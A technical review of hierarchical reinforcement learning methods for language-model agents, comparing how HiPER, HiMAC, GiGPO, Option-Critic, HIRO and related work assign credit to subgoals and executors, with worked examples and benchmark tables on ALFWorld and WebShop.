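ArCHer and Turn-PPO assign credit to each turn, but neither can assign credit to a plan that spans several turns. Suppose an agent spends six turns searching drawers for a cup that is on the countertop. Its mistake was deciding to search the drawers, and each command was a sensible way to do that. HiPER, which Peng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats such decisions as actions with their own advantages.

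### One turn, three decisions

The model fills in HiPER's three fields in a fixed order: KEEP or SWITCH, then the subgoal (copied after KEEP, new after SWITCH), then a command the game currently allows. The prompt describes a subgoal as something the agent can usually achieve in a few actions, so it should be neither the whole task nor a single command.

In one published run, an agent trained without examples of good subgoals had to put a clean knife on a side table. It needed seven turns and wrote three subgoals: "find a knife" (turns 1–3), "clean the knife 1" (turns 4–5) and "put a clean knife in sidetable" (turns 6–7).

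Let $q_t$ be 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and let $o_t$ be the subgoal. The probability $p_t$ of a turn has three factors: $p_t^{\text{switch}}$ for the KEEP or SWITCH decision, given the state and the old subgoal; $p_t^{\text{high}}$ for a new subgoal, given the state; and $p_t^{\text{low}}$ for the command, given the state and the current subgoal. Together they give

$$p_t = p_t^{\text{switch}}\cdot\big(p_t^{\text{high}}\big)^{q_t}\cdot p_t^{\text{low}}$$

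After KEEP, the exponent turns the middle factor into 1, because the model copies the old subgoal rather than choosing a new one. A language model writes from left to right, so each field depends on the ones before it, and one model can fill all three roles. The formula is slightly idealised. It omits the old subgoal from the middle factor, although the prompt contains it, and assumes perfect copying, although in one published run the model added an extra "the" to a subgoal it was supposed to keep.

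The logarithm of this product is a sum, so the policy gradient splits into three terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(A_t^{\text{switch}}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t^{\text{switch}} + q_t\,A_t^{\text{high}}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t^{\text{high}} + A_t^{\text{low}}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t^{\text{low}}\big)\Big]$$

All tokens in a field get that field's advantage, except the tokens of a copied subgoal, which get none. The update follows PPO, with separate clipping for each field.

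### Where the two levels meet

The three advantages come from a critic with two outputs. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ estimates the return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal in state $s$, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$ estimates it when the agent is pursuing subgoal $o$ in that state. Both outputs share one network, so HiPER uses only about 0.8% more memory than ordinary PPO.

Suppose segment $k$ starts at turn $b_k$, and the next segment starts at turn $b_{k+1}$. The advantage of an action is GAE that stops at the end of the segment:

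$$\hat A_t^{\text{low}} = \sum_{\ell=t}^{b_{k+1}-1}(\gamma\lambda)^{\ell-t}\,\delta_\ell^{\text{low}}, \qquad \delta_\ell^{\text{low}} = r_\ell + \gamma V_\ell^{\text{next}} - V^{\text{low}}(s_\ell,o_k)$$

On every turn of a segment except the last, $V^{\text{next}}$ is the low-level value of the next state under the same subgoal. On the last turn, it is $V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}})$, the high-level value of the state in which the next segment begins. This estimate stands in for everything that happens later, so an action's credit doesn't depend on how well the agent handles the next subgoal.

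For the planner, each segment counts as one long step. If the segment lasts $d_k$ turns and collects a discounted reward of $R_k$, then

$$\delta_k^{\text{high}} = R_k + \gamma^{d_k}V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}}) - V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_k}), \qquad \hat A_k^{\text{high}} = \delta_k^{\text{high}} + \gamma^{d_k}\lambda\,\hat A_{k+1}^{\text{high}}$$

This is GAE again, but from one subgoal to the next, and it runs to the end of the episode.

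The advantage for KEEP or SWITCH compares the two outputs in the same state:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{switch}} = (q_t-\beta_t)\big(V^{\text{high}}(s_t) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t,o_{t-1})\big)$$

where $\beta_t$ is the probability of SWITCH. Suppose the agent has just picked up the cup, but the subgoal is still "find a cup". If a fresh choice is worth 0.8 and carrying on is worth 0.5, the difference is 0.3. With $\beta_t = 0.2$, SWITCH gets $0.8 \times 0.3 = +0.24$ and KEEP gets $-0.2 \times 0.3 = -0.06$.

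This formula contains no reward, so the credit for switching comes entirely from the critic's estimates. Those estimates may be weak, because Peng and colleagues train $V^{\text{high}}$ only on states where the agent switched but need its value at every turn.

### Credit after a failed run

A small example shows what the boundary does. In the first segment, the agent finds and washes a cup. In the second, it should put the cup in the cabinet, but it wanders around the kitchen until it runs out of turns, so the return is 0. Let the discount and $\lambda$ both be 1. $V^{\text{high}}$ is 0.5 at the start and 0.8 at the boundary, where the agent holds a clean cup. $V^{\text{low}}$ is 0.6 at the start, under the first subgoal.

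| Decision | Calculation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First action, HiPER | 0.8 − 0.6 | +0.2 |
| First action, flat estimate with the same baseline | 0 − 0.6 | −0.6 |
| First subgoal | (0.8 − 0.5) + (0 − 0.8) | −0.5 |
| Second subgoal | 0 − 0.8 | −0.8 |

The first action helped to produce a clean cup, and HiPER gives it a positive advantage even though the run failed. The flat estimate gives it a negative advantage because of a later mistake. The two estimates have the same average over many runs if the boundary value is right. In that case, 80% of runs succeed from the boundary, and the flat advantage is +0.4 in those runs and −0.6 in the others, which averages to +0.2. HiPER gives +0.2 in every run, whatever happens after the boundary.

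The first subgoal is not protected in this way, because the boundary value enters its sum twice with opposite signs and cancels out, leaving the actual return minus 0.5. Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95 in their experiments, but that would only change the result to −0.46. The planner's credit is therefore almost as noisy as in a flat method, though there are far fewer subgoals than actions to assign credit to.

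HiPER's protection for actions also depends on the estimate of 0.8 being accurate. Suppose the agent has washed a mug instead of a cup, and only 30% of runs recover from there, but the critic still estimates the value at 0.8. The flat estimate for the first action averages −0.3, which correctly discourages it. HiPER gives the action +0.2 in every run, including the failures, so it rewards the mistake until the critic improves.

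Training on fresh runs corrects the critic over time. At the last boundary in a run, the training target is the actual outcome. At earlier boundaries, it is the critic's own estimate at the next boundary, so corrections after a bad outcome reach earlier boundaries one segment at a time.

Peng and colleagues also tried smaller critics, and the results suggest that the critic's estimates matter a lot. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, replacing the equally large critic with a 1.5-billion-parameter one lowered success on ALFWorld only from 97.4% to 96.1%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, using a 0.5-billion-parameter critic lowered success from 95.3% to 87.5% overall, and from 91.3% to 39.3% on tasks that require finding and placing two objects. VETTA's two-layer critic did well on the same benchmark, so size is probably not the only factor.

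### What the theorems assume

Peng and colleagues prove that HiPER's gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true policy gradient on average. The proof requires $\lambda = 1$ at both levels and critics that exactly match the true values. With learned critics and $\lambda = 0.95$, both sources of bias return.

A second theorem states that, under the same conditions, HiPER's estimate of an action's advantage varies no more than a flat estimate does. This is because the boundary value replaces the random course of the rest of the run, and the baseline takes into account the current subgoal as well as the state. HiPER's estimate varies less than the flat one when subgoals and boundaries carry information about the return that the state alone doesn't.

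The theorem is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. It covers the actions but not the subgoals or the switching decisions. It also compares HiPER with a flat method at $\lambda = 1$, the flat method's noisiest setting. Lowering $\lambda$ can reduce that noise, and the theorem doesn't show that HiPER would still have the advantage. The theorem also assumes exact critics, which rules out the overrated mug.

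### How much comes from the template

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, HiPER solved 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks, averaged over three random seeds. GiGPO, the strongest of the other methods, solved 90.8% and 75.2%.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which compares whole attempts at a task, as GRPO does. It also compares actions that the agent took from the same state in different attempts or at different times. An action's credit combines its attempt's advantage with its own advantage over the other actions from that state, so GiGPO needs neither a critic nor extra attempts.

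*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that GiGPO can assign credit wrongly when states look the same but the agents have made different progress. For example, two agents may stand before the same closed cabinet, one holding a clean cup and the other holding nothing. If the recorded state omits what they are holding, GiGPO credits their commands with a difference in outcome that the cup caused. HiPER's low-level value is partly protected from this error because a subgoal such as "put the cooled cup in cabinet" records some of the progress.

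HiPER's largest gain with the 7-billion-parameter model was on the two-object tasks, where it reached 95.5% and GiGPO reached 79.2%. It also learned faster than PPO and GRPO, passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, compared with about 140 for the other two. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it led GiGPO on WebShop by only 4 points (71.4% against 67.4%), which could be chance, since HiPER's result had a spread of 9 points across seeds.

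HiPER changes both the format of a turn and the way credit is calculated. To separate the two, Peng and colleagues trained the flat methods with HiPER's template, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld:

| Method | Ordinary prompt (%) | HiPER's template (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | – | 95.3 |

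The template made the untrained model worse and left GRPO at about 70%, but it raised PPO by 13 points and GiGPO by 4. The lead over GiGPO therefore shrinks from 8.6 points to 4.2, while GiGPO's own scores have a spread of 3.6 points across seeds.

It isn't clear why the template helps. The ordinary ReAct-style prompt tells the model to reason in writing before each command. HiPER's template requires exactly three fields, none of them for reasoning. PPO's gain could therefore come from the written subgoal, the shorter turns or both.

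A third difference between HiPER and PPO is that HiPER subtracts points from the environment's reward for every KEEP, which none of the other methods do. It gives no bonus for completed subgoals. As in the other methods, success earns 10 points and a turn in the wrong format loses 0.1. With the best setting, a penalty of 0.3 per KEEP, the seven-turn knife run would lose 1.2 points. An agent that kept one subgoal for all 50 turns would lose 14.7 points, more than it could gain from success.

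Without this penalty, HiPER's success rate was 76.6%, lower than PPO's with the same template. Penalties between 0.1 and 0.5 gave 90.9% to 95.3%. So HiPER's 14-point lead over PPO can't be credited to the new advantage estimates alone. Peng and colleagues don't report results for PPO with both the template and the penalty, which would settle the question.

### Why learned options collapse

Peng and colleagues added the penalty to stop the agent from committing to a single subgoal for a whole episode. Learned options have long had this problem. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how to learn options directly from the task's reward, without hand-written policies or subgoals. The designer chooses only the number of options, and gradient updates shape their internal policies and termination conditions.

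They tested this on the grid of four rooms from the original options paper. The agent learned about as fast as flat methods and recovered faster when the goal moved after 1,000 episodes. Its options also tended to end near the doorways, which Sutton and colleagues had chosen by hand as endpoints for their options.

The rule for stopping is simple. After each step, the update changes the termination probability $\beta$ of the current option in proportion to

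$$V(s) - Q(s,o)$$

where $Q(s,o)$ is the value of continuing with option $o$ and $V(s)$ is the value of choosing afresh. If the current option is worse than a fresh choice, it becomes more likely to stop. HiPER's switching advantage contains the same difference, with $V^{\text{high}}$ for $V$ and $V^{\text{low}}$ for $Q$. Averaged over KEEP and SWITCH, its effect on $\beta$ is exactly the Option-Critic update, apart from PPO's clipping.

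Options learned this way often degenerate. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says that typically either one option solves the whole task or the agent switches options at every step. In both cases the hierarchy serves no purpose. The reward does not discourage this, because a policy that chooses single actions can already be optimal.

*When Do Options Help?* (2026) explains the drift towards constant switching. If the agent always chooses the option with the highest estimated value, $V(s)$ is the maximum of the $Q$ values, so $V(s) - Q(s,o)$ can't be negative. Training therefore makes an option worth 0.79 more likely to stop if another is worth 0.80, and never makes stopping less likely. The paper concludes that a termination rule trained only for return cannot improve performance. It also proves that an agent that chooses a new option at every step is equivalent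 to a flat agent whose actions are pairs of an option and a command.

HiPER is less prone to this drift because $V^{\text{high}}$ is an average over the subgoals the model might write, not a maximum. Suppose the model writes a subgoal worth 0.8 half the time and one worth 0.4 otherwise. A fresh choice is then worth 0.6, so an agent already pursuing the better subgoal does better to keep it. But if the planner improves until it always writes the better one, the difference falls to zero. The outcome reward then favors neither KEEP nor SWITCH, and even a small penalty can determine which the agent chooses.

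Researchers have usually charged for switching, the opposite of what HiPER does. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, argue that an agent with limited computing time should deliberate only when it has to. They subtract a cost $\eta$ for each switch, which changes the stopping rule to

$$V(s) - Q(s,o) - \eta$$

The agent now benefits from stopping an option only if a new choice is better by more than $\eta$. An option that lasts $d$ steps on average incurs a penalty of $\eta/d$ per step, so longer options are penalized less per step. Harb and colleagues report better scores on Atari games and options that were easier to interpret. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty with a learned one that depends on the state and the current option.

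*Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) instead trains a small number of options on many tasks at once. One option can solve a single task, but it is unlikely to solve all of them. ALFWorld's six task types give HiPER some of this variety. Klissarov and colleagues still list a general solution to option collapse among the field's open problems.

### Did HiPER avoid the collapse?

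Peng and colleagues tracked how often the agent switched subgoals during training on ALFWorld. Switching became more frequent at first and then settled, and segment length also settled. The agent neither switched at every turn nor kept one subgoal throughout. They conclude that useful planning can emerge from outcome rewards alone.

The penalty for KEEP weakens that conclusion because it directly discourages one of the two forms of collapse. The version without the penalty would be a better test, but Peng and colleagues report only its success rate, which is low enough to suggest that something went wrong but doesn't show whether the agent stopped switching.

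Stable switching also doesn't guarantee that a new subgoal differs from the old one. The published ALFWorld runs look sensible. An agent told to cool a cup switched subgoals when it picked up the cup and again when the cup was cold, although the subgoals' wording overlapped. The published WebShop run is less convincing. The agent's first subgoal repeated nearly the whole shopping request, which the prompt forbids. When the agent opened a product page, it wrote SWITCH and then repeated the same conditions with the colour moved earlier.

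Peng and colleagues read this as a new focus on the colour, but it is also the easiest way to avoid the penalty for a KEEP. One run can't show which explanation is right, but it would be easy to count how many switches change the subgoal's meaning.

### Crediting segments without a critic

Overrating a subgoal boundary is a risk only if a critic estimates its value. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) use repeated attempts instead of a critic. Their method, hierarchical preference learning, works offline and starts with successful runs by GPT-4o. They train a smaller model to imitate these runs and keep a frozen copy of it as the reference policy.

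Next, they cut each expert run into segments. The reference policy starts from the same point as each expert segment and produces an alternative of the same length. To estimate the value of a segment, they carry it out, let the reference policy finish the task five times, and average the outcomes:

$$\hat r(G) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}R(\tau^{(j)}), \qquad M = 5$$

In their example, which uses three attempts for simplicity, the agent washes an apple that belongs in the fridge. From there, two attempts succeed and one fails when the agent tries to put the apple into the closed fridge. The segment's value is therefore 0.67.

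This average serves the same purpose as HiPER's boundary value, but it is calculated from real continuations, so it isn't affected by a critic's errors. Five attempts give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 22 percentage points if the true success rate is 50%. The estimate also measures what the frozen policy can achieve from that point, which may be less than the trained agent could achieve.

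Training then uses DPO on pairs of segments. With $c$ for the history before the segment, $G^{+}$ for the expert's version and $G^{-}$ for the alternative, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(G^{+}\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(G^{+}\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(G^{-}\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(G^{-}\mid c)}\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed scale, not a termination probability. The estimated values don't appear in this loss. Gao and colleagues use them to filter the pairs and decide their order. Training begins with short segments in which the expert is clearly better, and later adds longer segments and closer comparisons. The full method also includes imitation and DPO on whole runs and from individual turns.

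The attempts take a lot of compute. For ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, collecting the segment data took about 200,000 model calls and around four hours, while estimating values for each turn took about 750,000 calls and over six hours. The full method also needs the single-turn data, so segments save compute only if they replace that data.

Gao and colleagues also prove that segments of a suitable length give a loss with much lower variance and little extra bias, but their formula for this length is hard to apply. With a discount of 0.95, the $\beta$ of 0.3 from their experiments, a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerated bias of 0.1, the formula gives a segment of 94 turns, but their ALFWorld runs ended after 30.

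They tested four ways of cutting the runs on ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode-SQL, where the agent answers questions by querying a database. The scores average six measures from these benchmarks over three seeds:

| Training method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on whole runs | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| DPO from single turns | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| Full method, three equal segments per run | 58.5 | 65.2 |
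| Full method, a cut every three turns | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| Full method, cuts where the reference policy is uncertain | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| Full method, GPT-4o chooses the cuts | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Every version of the full method beat both simpler ones. Removing the segment comparisons hurt more than removing the comparisons of whole runs or single turns. The order of training also mattered. In a separate test with the 7-billion-parameter model, using all pairs from the beginning lowered the average from 67.8 to 65.3.

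The exact position of the cuts seems less important. GPT-4o's cuts gave the best average at both model sizes, but with the larger model they beat a cut every three turns by only 1 point, while cutting every three turns beat DPO from single turns by 2.5 points. HiPER's ablations don't test boundaries at fixed intervals, so it is unclear how much its learned switching improves on a cut every few turns.

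## Keeping training stable when planner and executor both change

The value of a subgoal depends on how well the executor carries it out, and training keeps changing the executor. Let $R$ be the discounted reward collected during a segment, $d$ the segment's length and $s'$ the state in which it ends. The value of choosing subgoal $g$ in state $s$ is

$$Q^{\text{hi}}(s,g) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\text{lo}}}\big[R + \gamma^{d}\,V^{\text{hi}}(s')\big]$$

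and $R$, $d$ and $s'$ all depend on the executor's policy $\pi^{\text{lo}}$.

Suppose a clean cup is worth 0.8 to the agent and a dirty one 0.2. Early in training, the executor completes "clean the cup" one time in five, so the subgoal is worth 0.32, ignoring discounting. Later it succeeds nine times in ten, and the subgoal is worth 0.74. A planner that learns from an even mix of old and new records will estimate the value at 0.53. It will then choose a subgoal worth 0.6, such as "find a cup that is already clean", even though cleaning the cup is now the better choice.

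ArCHer could reuse old records because the environment's reply to a turn doesn't depend on which version of the policy wrote the turn. The result of a subgoal, however, does depend on which version of the executor carried it out. A critic's estimates therefore become outdated as the executor changes, though fresh runs gradually correct them. Changes in the planner also affect the executor, which trains on whatever subgoals the planner currently writes. Klissarov and colleagues add that the rules for starting and stopping a subgoal change too, but note that reinforcement learning has always tolerated some non-stationarity, for example between a policy and its critic.

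### Relabelling old subgoals

Training only on fresh runs, as HiPER does, avoids most of the problem but wastes data. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, a method that keeps records of old runs and edits them. HIRO controls a simulated four-legged robot. At regular intervals the planner picks a subgoal, which is a desired change in the robot's position and posture. The executor earns more reward the closer the robot gets to that subgoal.

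Suppose the planner once ordered a move north and a clumsy executor went east. The current executor would obey, so the record now misleads the planner. HIRO keeps the recorded states, movements and rewards, but replaces the order with one that makes the recorded movements as likely as possible under the current executor:

$$\tilde g = \arg\max_{g}\ \sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\log \pi^{\text{lo}}(a_i\mid s_i,g_i)$$

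Here $c$ is the number of steps in the segment, and $g_i$ is the order $g$ adjusted for how far the robot has already moved. HIRO compares only ten candidates: the original order, the change that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change. In the example, it would probably choose something close to "move east".

A statistically cleaner remedy is to keep the order the planner gave and weight each record by how much more likely the current executor is to make the same movements than the old one was. The weights for each movement multiply across the segment, so if each of ten movements has become twice as likely, the record counts 1,024 times as much. Nachum and colleagues tried this and found it too noisy to work.

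Their other tests give mixed evidence about how serious the problem is. HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks without any correction, but the correction helped a lot on the two hardest, where the robot has to push a block out of its way or into a chasm. Training the executor first and then freezing it beat the full method when the robot only had to gather apples and avoid bombs. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where each stage needs different movements that a frozen executor can't learn.

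### Training the planner for a perfect executor

The hierarchical actor-critic in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) values a subgoal by what a perfect executor would do with it, whereas HIRO uses what the current executor would do. A perfect executor's behavior doesn't change during training.

They achieve this by rewriting the record after each segment. If the planner sets state A as the subgoal and the executor ends up in state B, the record is changed to list B as the subgoal and mark it as reached. The planner loses one point for each subgoal it uses before the task is complete, regardless of how efficiently the executor moved. The planner therefore learns which sequence of states leads to the goal, while the executor separately learns how to get from one state to the next.

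The rewritten records include only subgoals that the executor reached, so the planner gets no evidence about ones that are too far away. Its critic may then assign such subgoals high values by accident. To prevent this, the method tests 30% of subgoals. During a test, the executor acts without its usual exploratory noise, and if it fails to reach the subgoal within $H$ steps, the planner gets a reward of $-H$.

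Levy and colleagues checked both parts of this rule. Without tests, the planner learned to set unrealistic subgoals, and its critic assigned them high values. When they penalised every miss, including misses caused by exploratory noise, performance also fell, probably because the planner chose subgoals that were too easy and needed more of them. A planner therefore needs some evidence of what its executor can't do, but it shouldn't be penalised for the executor's random mistakes.

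Their method beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks, but it also relabels the goal of the whole task to get more use out of failed attempts. HIRO doesn't do this, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method treats stale records. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) argues that a rewritten subgoal suits the executor that made the record, not the current one. An order to reach B might now take the agent somewhere else.

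### Subgoals written in language

HIRO's relabelling would need a way to generate and score candidate subgoals to work with written ones. Language models can already do the scoring, because they assign a probability to any recorded command under any subgoal. Generating candidates is harder for text than for vectors, which can be varied randomly. Another model would have to write plausible alternatives to "clean the cup" based on what the agent did.

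The score could also be misleading in two ways. First, a subgoal such as "go to sinkbasin 1, then clean cup 1 with sinkbasin 1" makes the recorded commands almost certain, so relabelling would favour subgoals that spell out the commands. Second, if the recorded turns include reasoning, that reasoning may mention the old subgoal, which would make it unlikely under any other subgoal. Scoring only the command tokens would fix the second problem but not the first.

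Hindsight subgoals are harder to define in language than in the robot tasks, where a subgoal is a complete state, because a sentence describes only part of a state. If the executor fails to wash the cup, the rewritten subgoal might be "be at the sink" or "be at the sink holding a dirty cup". Both are true, but the first would get credit for the executor holding the cup, which it doesn't mention. The method would also need a way to judge whether the executor has achieved whatever a sentence describes. Even for robots, Levy and colleagues had to set by hand how close the state must be to a subgoal to count as reaching it.

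Subgoal tests would carry over most easily to language-model agents. In each test, the executor would pick its most likely token at each step instead of sampling, and the planner would lose points if the judge found that the executor had not completed the subgoal.

### One iteration of HiMAC

*HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids relabelling by using fresh runs and training the two levels in turn. One model acts as both planner and executor. It first writes a complete list of subgoals for the task, then works through the list, writing a special marker to signal that a subgoal is complete. If it takes too long on a subgoal, the episode ends with a penalty.

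Each iteration has two phases, and both use GRPO's comparison within a group instead of a critic:

1. In phase A, the model writes a group of plans for the same task.
2. The executor carries out each plan once, always choosing its most likely token.
3. GRPO turns these returns into advantages for the plans, and the update uses only the plans' tokens.
4. Phase B takes the plan with the highest return and keeps it fixed.
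5. The executor attempts that plan several times, now with random sampling.
6. The update compares these attempts with one another and uses only the command tokens.

In phase B, all the attempts follow the same plan, so a difference in return can't come from the planning. Phase A lacks this control, because each plan's return also depends on how well the executor carried it out.

### Blaming the plan for a failed execution

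Suppose phase A tries four plans for the cup task, with a reward of 1 for success. Two succeed, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5:

| Plan | Execution | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, clean and store the cup | Correct | 1 | +1 |
| The same steps in other words | Executor never opens the cabinet | 0 | −1 |
| Find and store the cup, with no washing | Correct | 0 | −1 |
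| Find the sink, then a cup, then clean and store it | Correct | 1 | +1 |

The second plan was good and the third could never have worked, but both get −1. If the executor had failed on all four, every plan would have the same reward, and the planner would learn nothing from the group even if three of the plans were good. The choice of best plan would also be arbitrary. Phase B could still make progress, because its random sampling might produce a success.

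Executing plans without random sampling removes sampling noise, and Jin and colleagues argue that this isolates the quality of the plan from noise in the execution. But if the executor's most likely command is wrong, the plan fails every time. One run also can't show whether a plan works nine times in ten or half the time.

In some settings, execution often fails even when the plan is good. *ALFWorld* tasks are fairly orderly, but *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) gave an agent human-written plans for web tasks, and the agent still succeeded only 36.4% of the time. If that executor ran groups of four perfect plans, and the runs were independent, all four would fail in about 16% of groups. In another 82%, some would succeed and some would fail, so the update would discourage at least one perfect plan.

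In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a model declare one of four planning modes and sent each task to an executor built for that mode. On ALFWorld, success rose from 48% with a general-purpose executor to 92% with the matched executors. They conclude that final success alone can't distinguish a bad plan from bad execution.

Running each plan several times would give a better estimate but take several times the compute. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) instead rewards a planner partly for how much its written reasoning raises the executor's success rate above the rate without that reasoning. Its analysis assumes a frozen executor, so it doesn't cover one that is still learning.

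### Does alternation hold the other level still?

Jin and colleagues say that alternation turns an unstable two-level problem into a sequence of stationary ones. This would be true if each level had its own weights. In HiMAC both phases update the same weights $\theta$. Restricting the update to plan tokens limits which text the model learns from, but not which of its behaviours change. After a step of size $\eta$ on the planner's objective $J_{\text{plan}}$, the log-probability of a command $a$ under subgoal $g$ and observations $o$ changes by roughly

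$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,g)\;\approx\;\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,g)\cdot\nabla_\theta J_{\text{plan}}(\theta)$$

This is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular, which the method doesn't ensure. The executor isn't frozen, so by the time phase B begins, it differs slightly from the one that scored the plans. The change may be harmless because a single update is small.

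It is also unclear how much non-stationarity there was to remove. The classic problem comes from old records, outdated critics or separate learners that adapt to each other. HiMAC has no replay buffer or critic. With fresh runs, one set of weights and one outcome reward, updating both levels together is the policy gradient for a single agent. HiPER does this with its three fields. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92.1% for HiMAC. The two were about equal on WebShop (83.3% and 84.1%). These figures come from separate papers, so they don't rank the methods, but they show that good results are possible without alternation.

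Another drawback of alternation is that the planner learns to suit the executor's current abilities. Suppose one plan succeeds 10% of the time today but would reach 95% with practice, while another succeeds 60% of the time and can never exceed 70%. Phase A will usually favour the second plan, and phase B will then train the executor only on that plan. The executor may never learn the skill that the first plan needs, and eventually the planner stops proposing the first plan. Levy and colleagues' perfect-executor assumption guards against this, whereas HiMAC has only a mild penalty for drifting from the original model.

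Jin and colleagues present the same dynamic as a benefit. Simple plans succeed first, and harder ones become worthwhile as the executor improves, so the agent creates its own curriculum. Their evidence is one task, "put a candle in toilet". An early plan had the agent waste time on a closed cabinet, while a later one sent it straight to the countertop and added a final check. They don't measure whether plans became more complex across tasks.

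### HiMAC's results

HiMAC had the highest overall success rate on all three benchmarks. The third is a version of Sokoban that the agent sees as images. The table shows the strongest flat method in each case, with GiGPO's better variant where there were two:

| Benchmark and model size | HiMAC (%) | Best flat method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 89.9 | 86.7 (GiGPO) |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 92.1 | 90.8 (GiGPO) |
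| WebShop, 1.5B | 83.4 | 67.4 (GiGPO) |
| WebShop, 7B | 84.1 | 75.2 (GiGPO) |
| Sokoban, 3B | 83.8 | 81.1 (GiGPO) |
| Sokoban, 7B | 87.5 | 83.9 (GRPO) |
| Sokoban, 8B | 90.6 | 82.9 (GRPO) |

The 16-point lead on WebShop is far larger than the spread across three seeds, but the leads on ALFWorld are not. The 7-billion-parameter model is ahead there by 1.3 points, and its results have a spread of 3.5 points.

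HiMAC also reached 75% on ALFWorld in slightly fewer iterations than GiGPO, about 110 against 115. But each HiMAC iteration runs one group of episodes to score the plans and another to train the executor. If both groups contain eight episodes, the group size Jin and colleagues give for all their tasks, HiMAC used nearly twice as many episodes as GiGPO to reach that level. The claim that HiMAC learns from less data therefore looks doubtful.

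They tested the parts of the method with the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full HiMAC | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| Random plan in phase B | 89.7 | 81.5 |
| Fixed number of steps per subgoal | 88.2 | 79.8 |
| Both levels updated together | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| Flat GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |

Without alternation, scores fell by 6.8 points on ALFWorld and 9.3 on WebShop. Jin and colleagues take this as proof that non-stationarity was the problem, but noisier advantages are another plausible explanation. If the executor's attempts no longer share one fixed plan, their returns depend on the quality of the plan as well as the execution. Jin and colleagues don't say how the simultaneous version forms its groups or whether it uses as many episodes. Testing alternation with two separate models would help settle the matter, because the frozen model would then actually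 stay fixed.

Choosing the best plan matters less. Using a random plan from the same group lowered performance by only about 2.5 points, within the full method's spread on ALFWorld. Occasionally training on plans that failed would therefore keep the executor practising skills it lacks, with little loss in performance.

### Updating both levels at once

The best evidence against the need for alternation comes from maths problems. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner that writes advice on how to solve a problem and an executor that writes the solution. The basic version uses two models and freezes one while updating the other. On maths benchmarks, the two models scored 1 to 2 points higher on average than a single model that wrote a plan before its solution. On a test of judging other models' answers, the result depended on the base model, and with Qwen2.5-7B the single model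 did better.

For problems that take several rounds of advice and work, Wan and colleagues switched to one shared model and updated both roles together. On a set of 133 problems, the shared model learned noticeably faster than two separate models. All versions were tested on the problems they trained on and eventually solved nearly all of them, so the test measures only learning speed. A shared model also learns from twice as much text whether or not the roles are updated together, so the simultaneous updates may not explain the faster learning.

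The shared version also collapsed into endless repetition or empty replies under some limits on the number and length of turns. In a separate experiment with two models of 1 billion parameters each, the planner could break a problem into parts, rewrite it or leave it unchanged. It soon left every problem unchanged, which was the easiest way to avoid formatting penalties. The 8-billion-parameter planner kept using all three options. A planner can thus learn to stop planning because of its own limits, as well as the executor's.

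Other recent systems divide the training differently. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) trains two separate models in turn, first the executor with the planner frozen, then the planner with the executor frozen. Neither model has to adjust to changes in the other while it trains, but the executor never adapts to the final planner. *MATCH* (2026), a system for robot navigation, freezes an executor from an earlier stage while the planner learns to imitate a teacher. It then trains both together, with separate advantages, so the executor trains on the subgoals it will receive. *CoDA* (2025) has no separate stages and updates one shared model from a single reward for the whole run.

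### When subgoals shrink to a single turn

Even with fresh data, how long each subgoal lasts can also drift. Peng and colleagues penalised HiPER for keeping a subgoal and didn't report how often it switched without that penalty. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured switching in a 0.6-billion-parameter model. By the end of training, the agent was dropping a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of all turns on ALFWorld and 60% on WebShop. At that rate, the planner is close to choosing single commands. HiPER's penalty would have pushed the agent to switch even more in these runs, because it is designed to stop subgoals from lasting too long.

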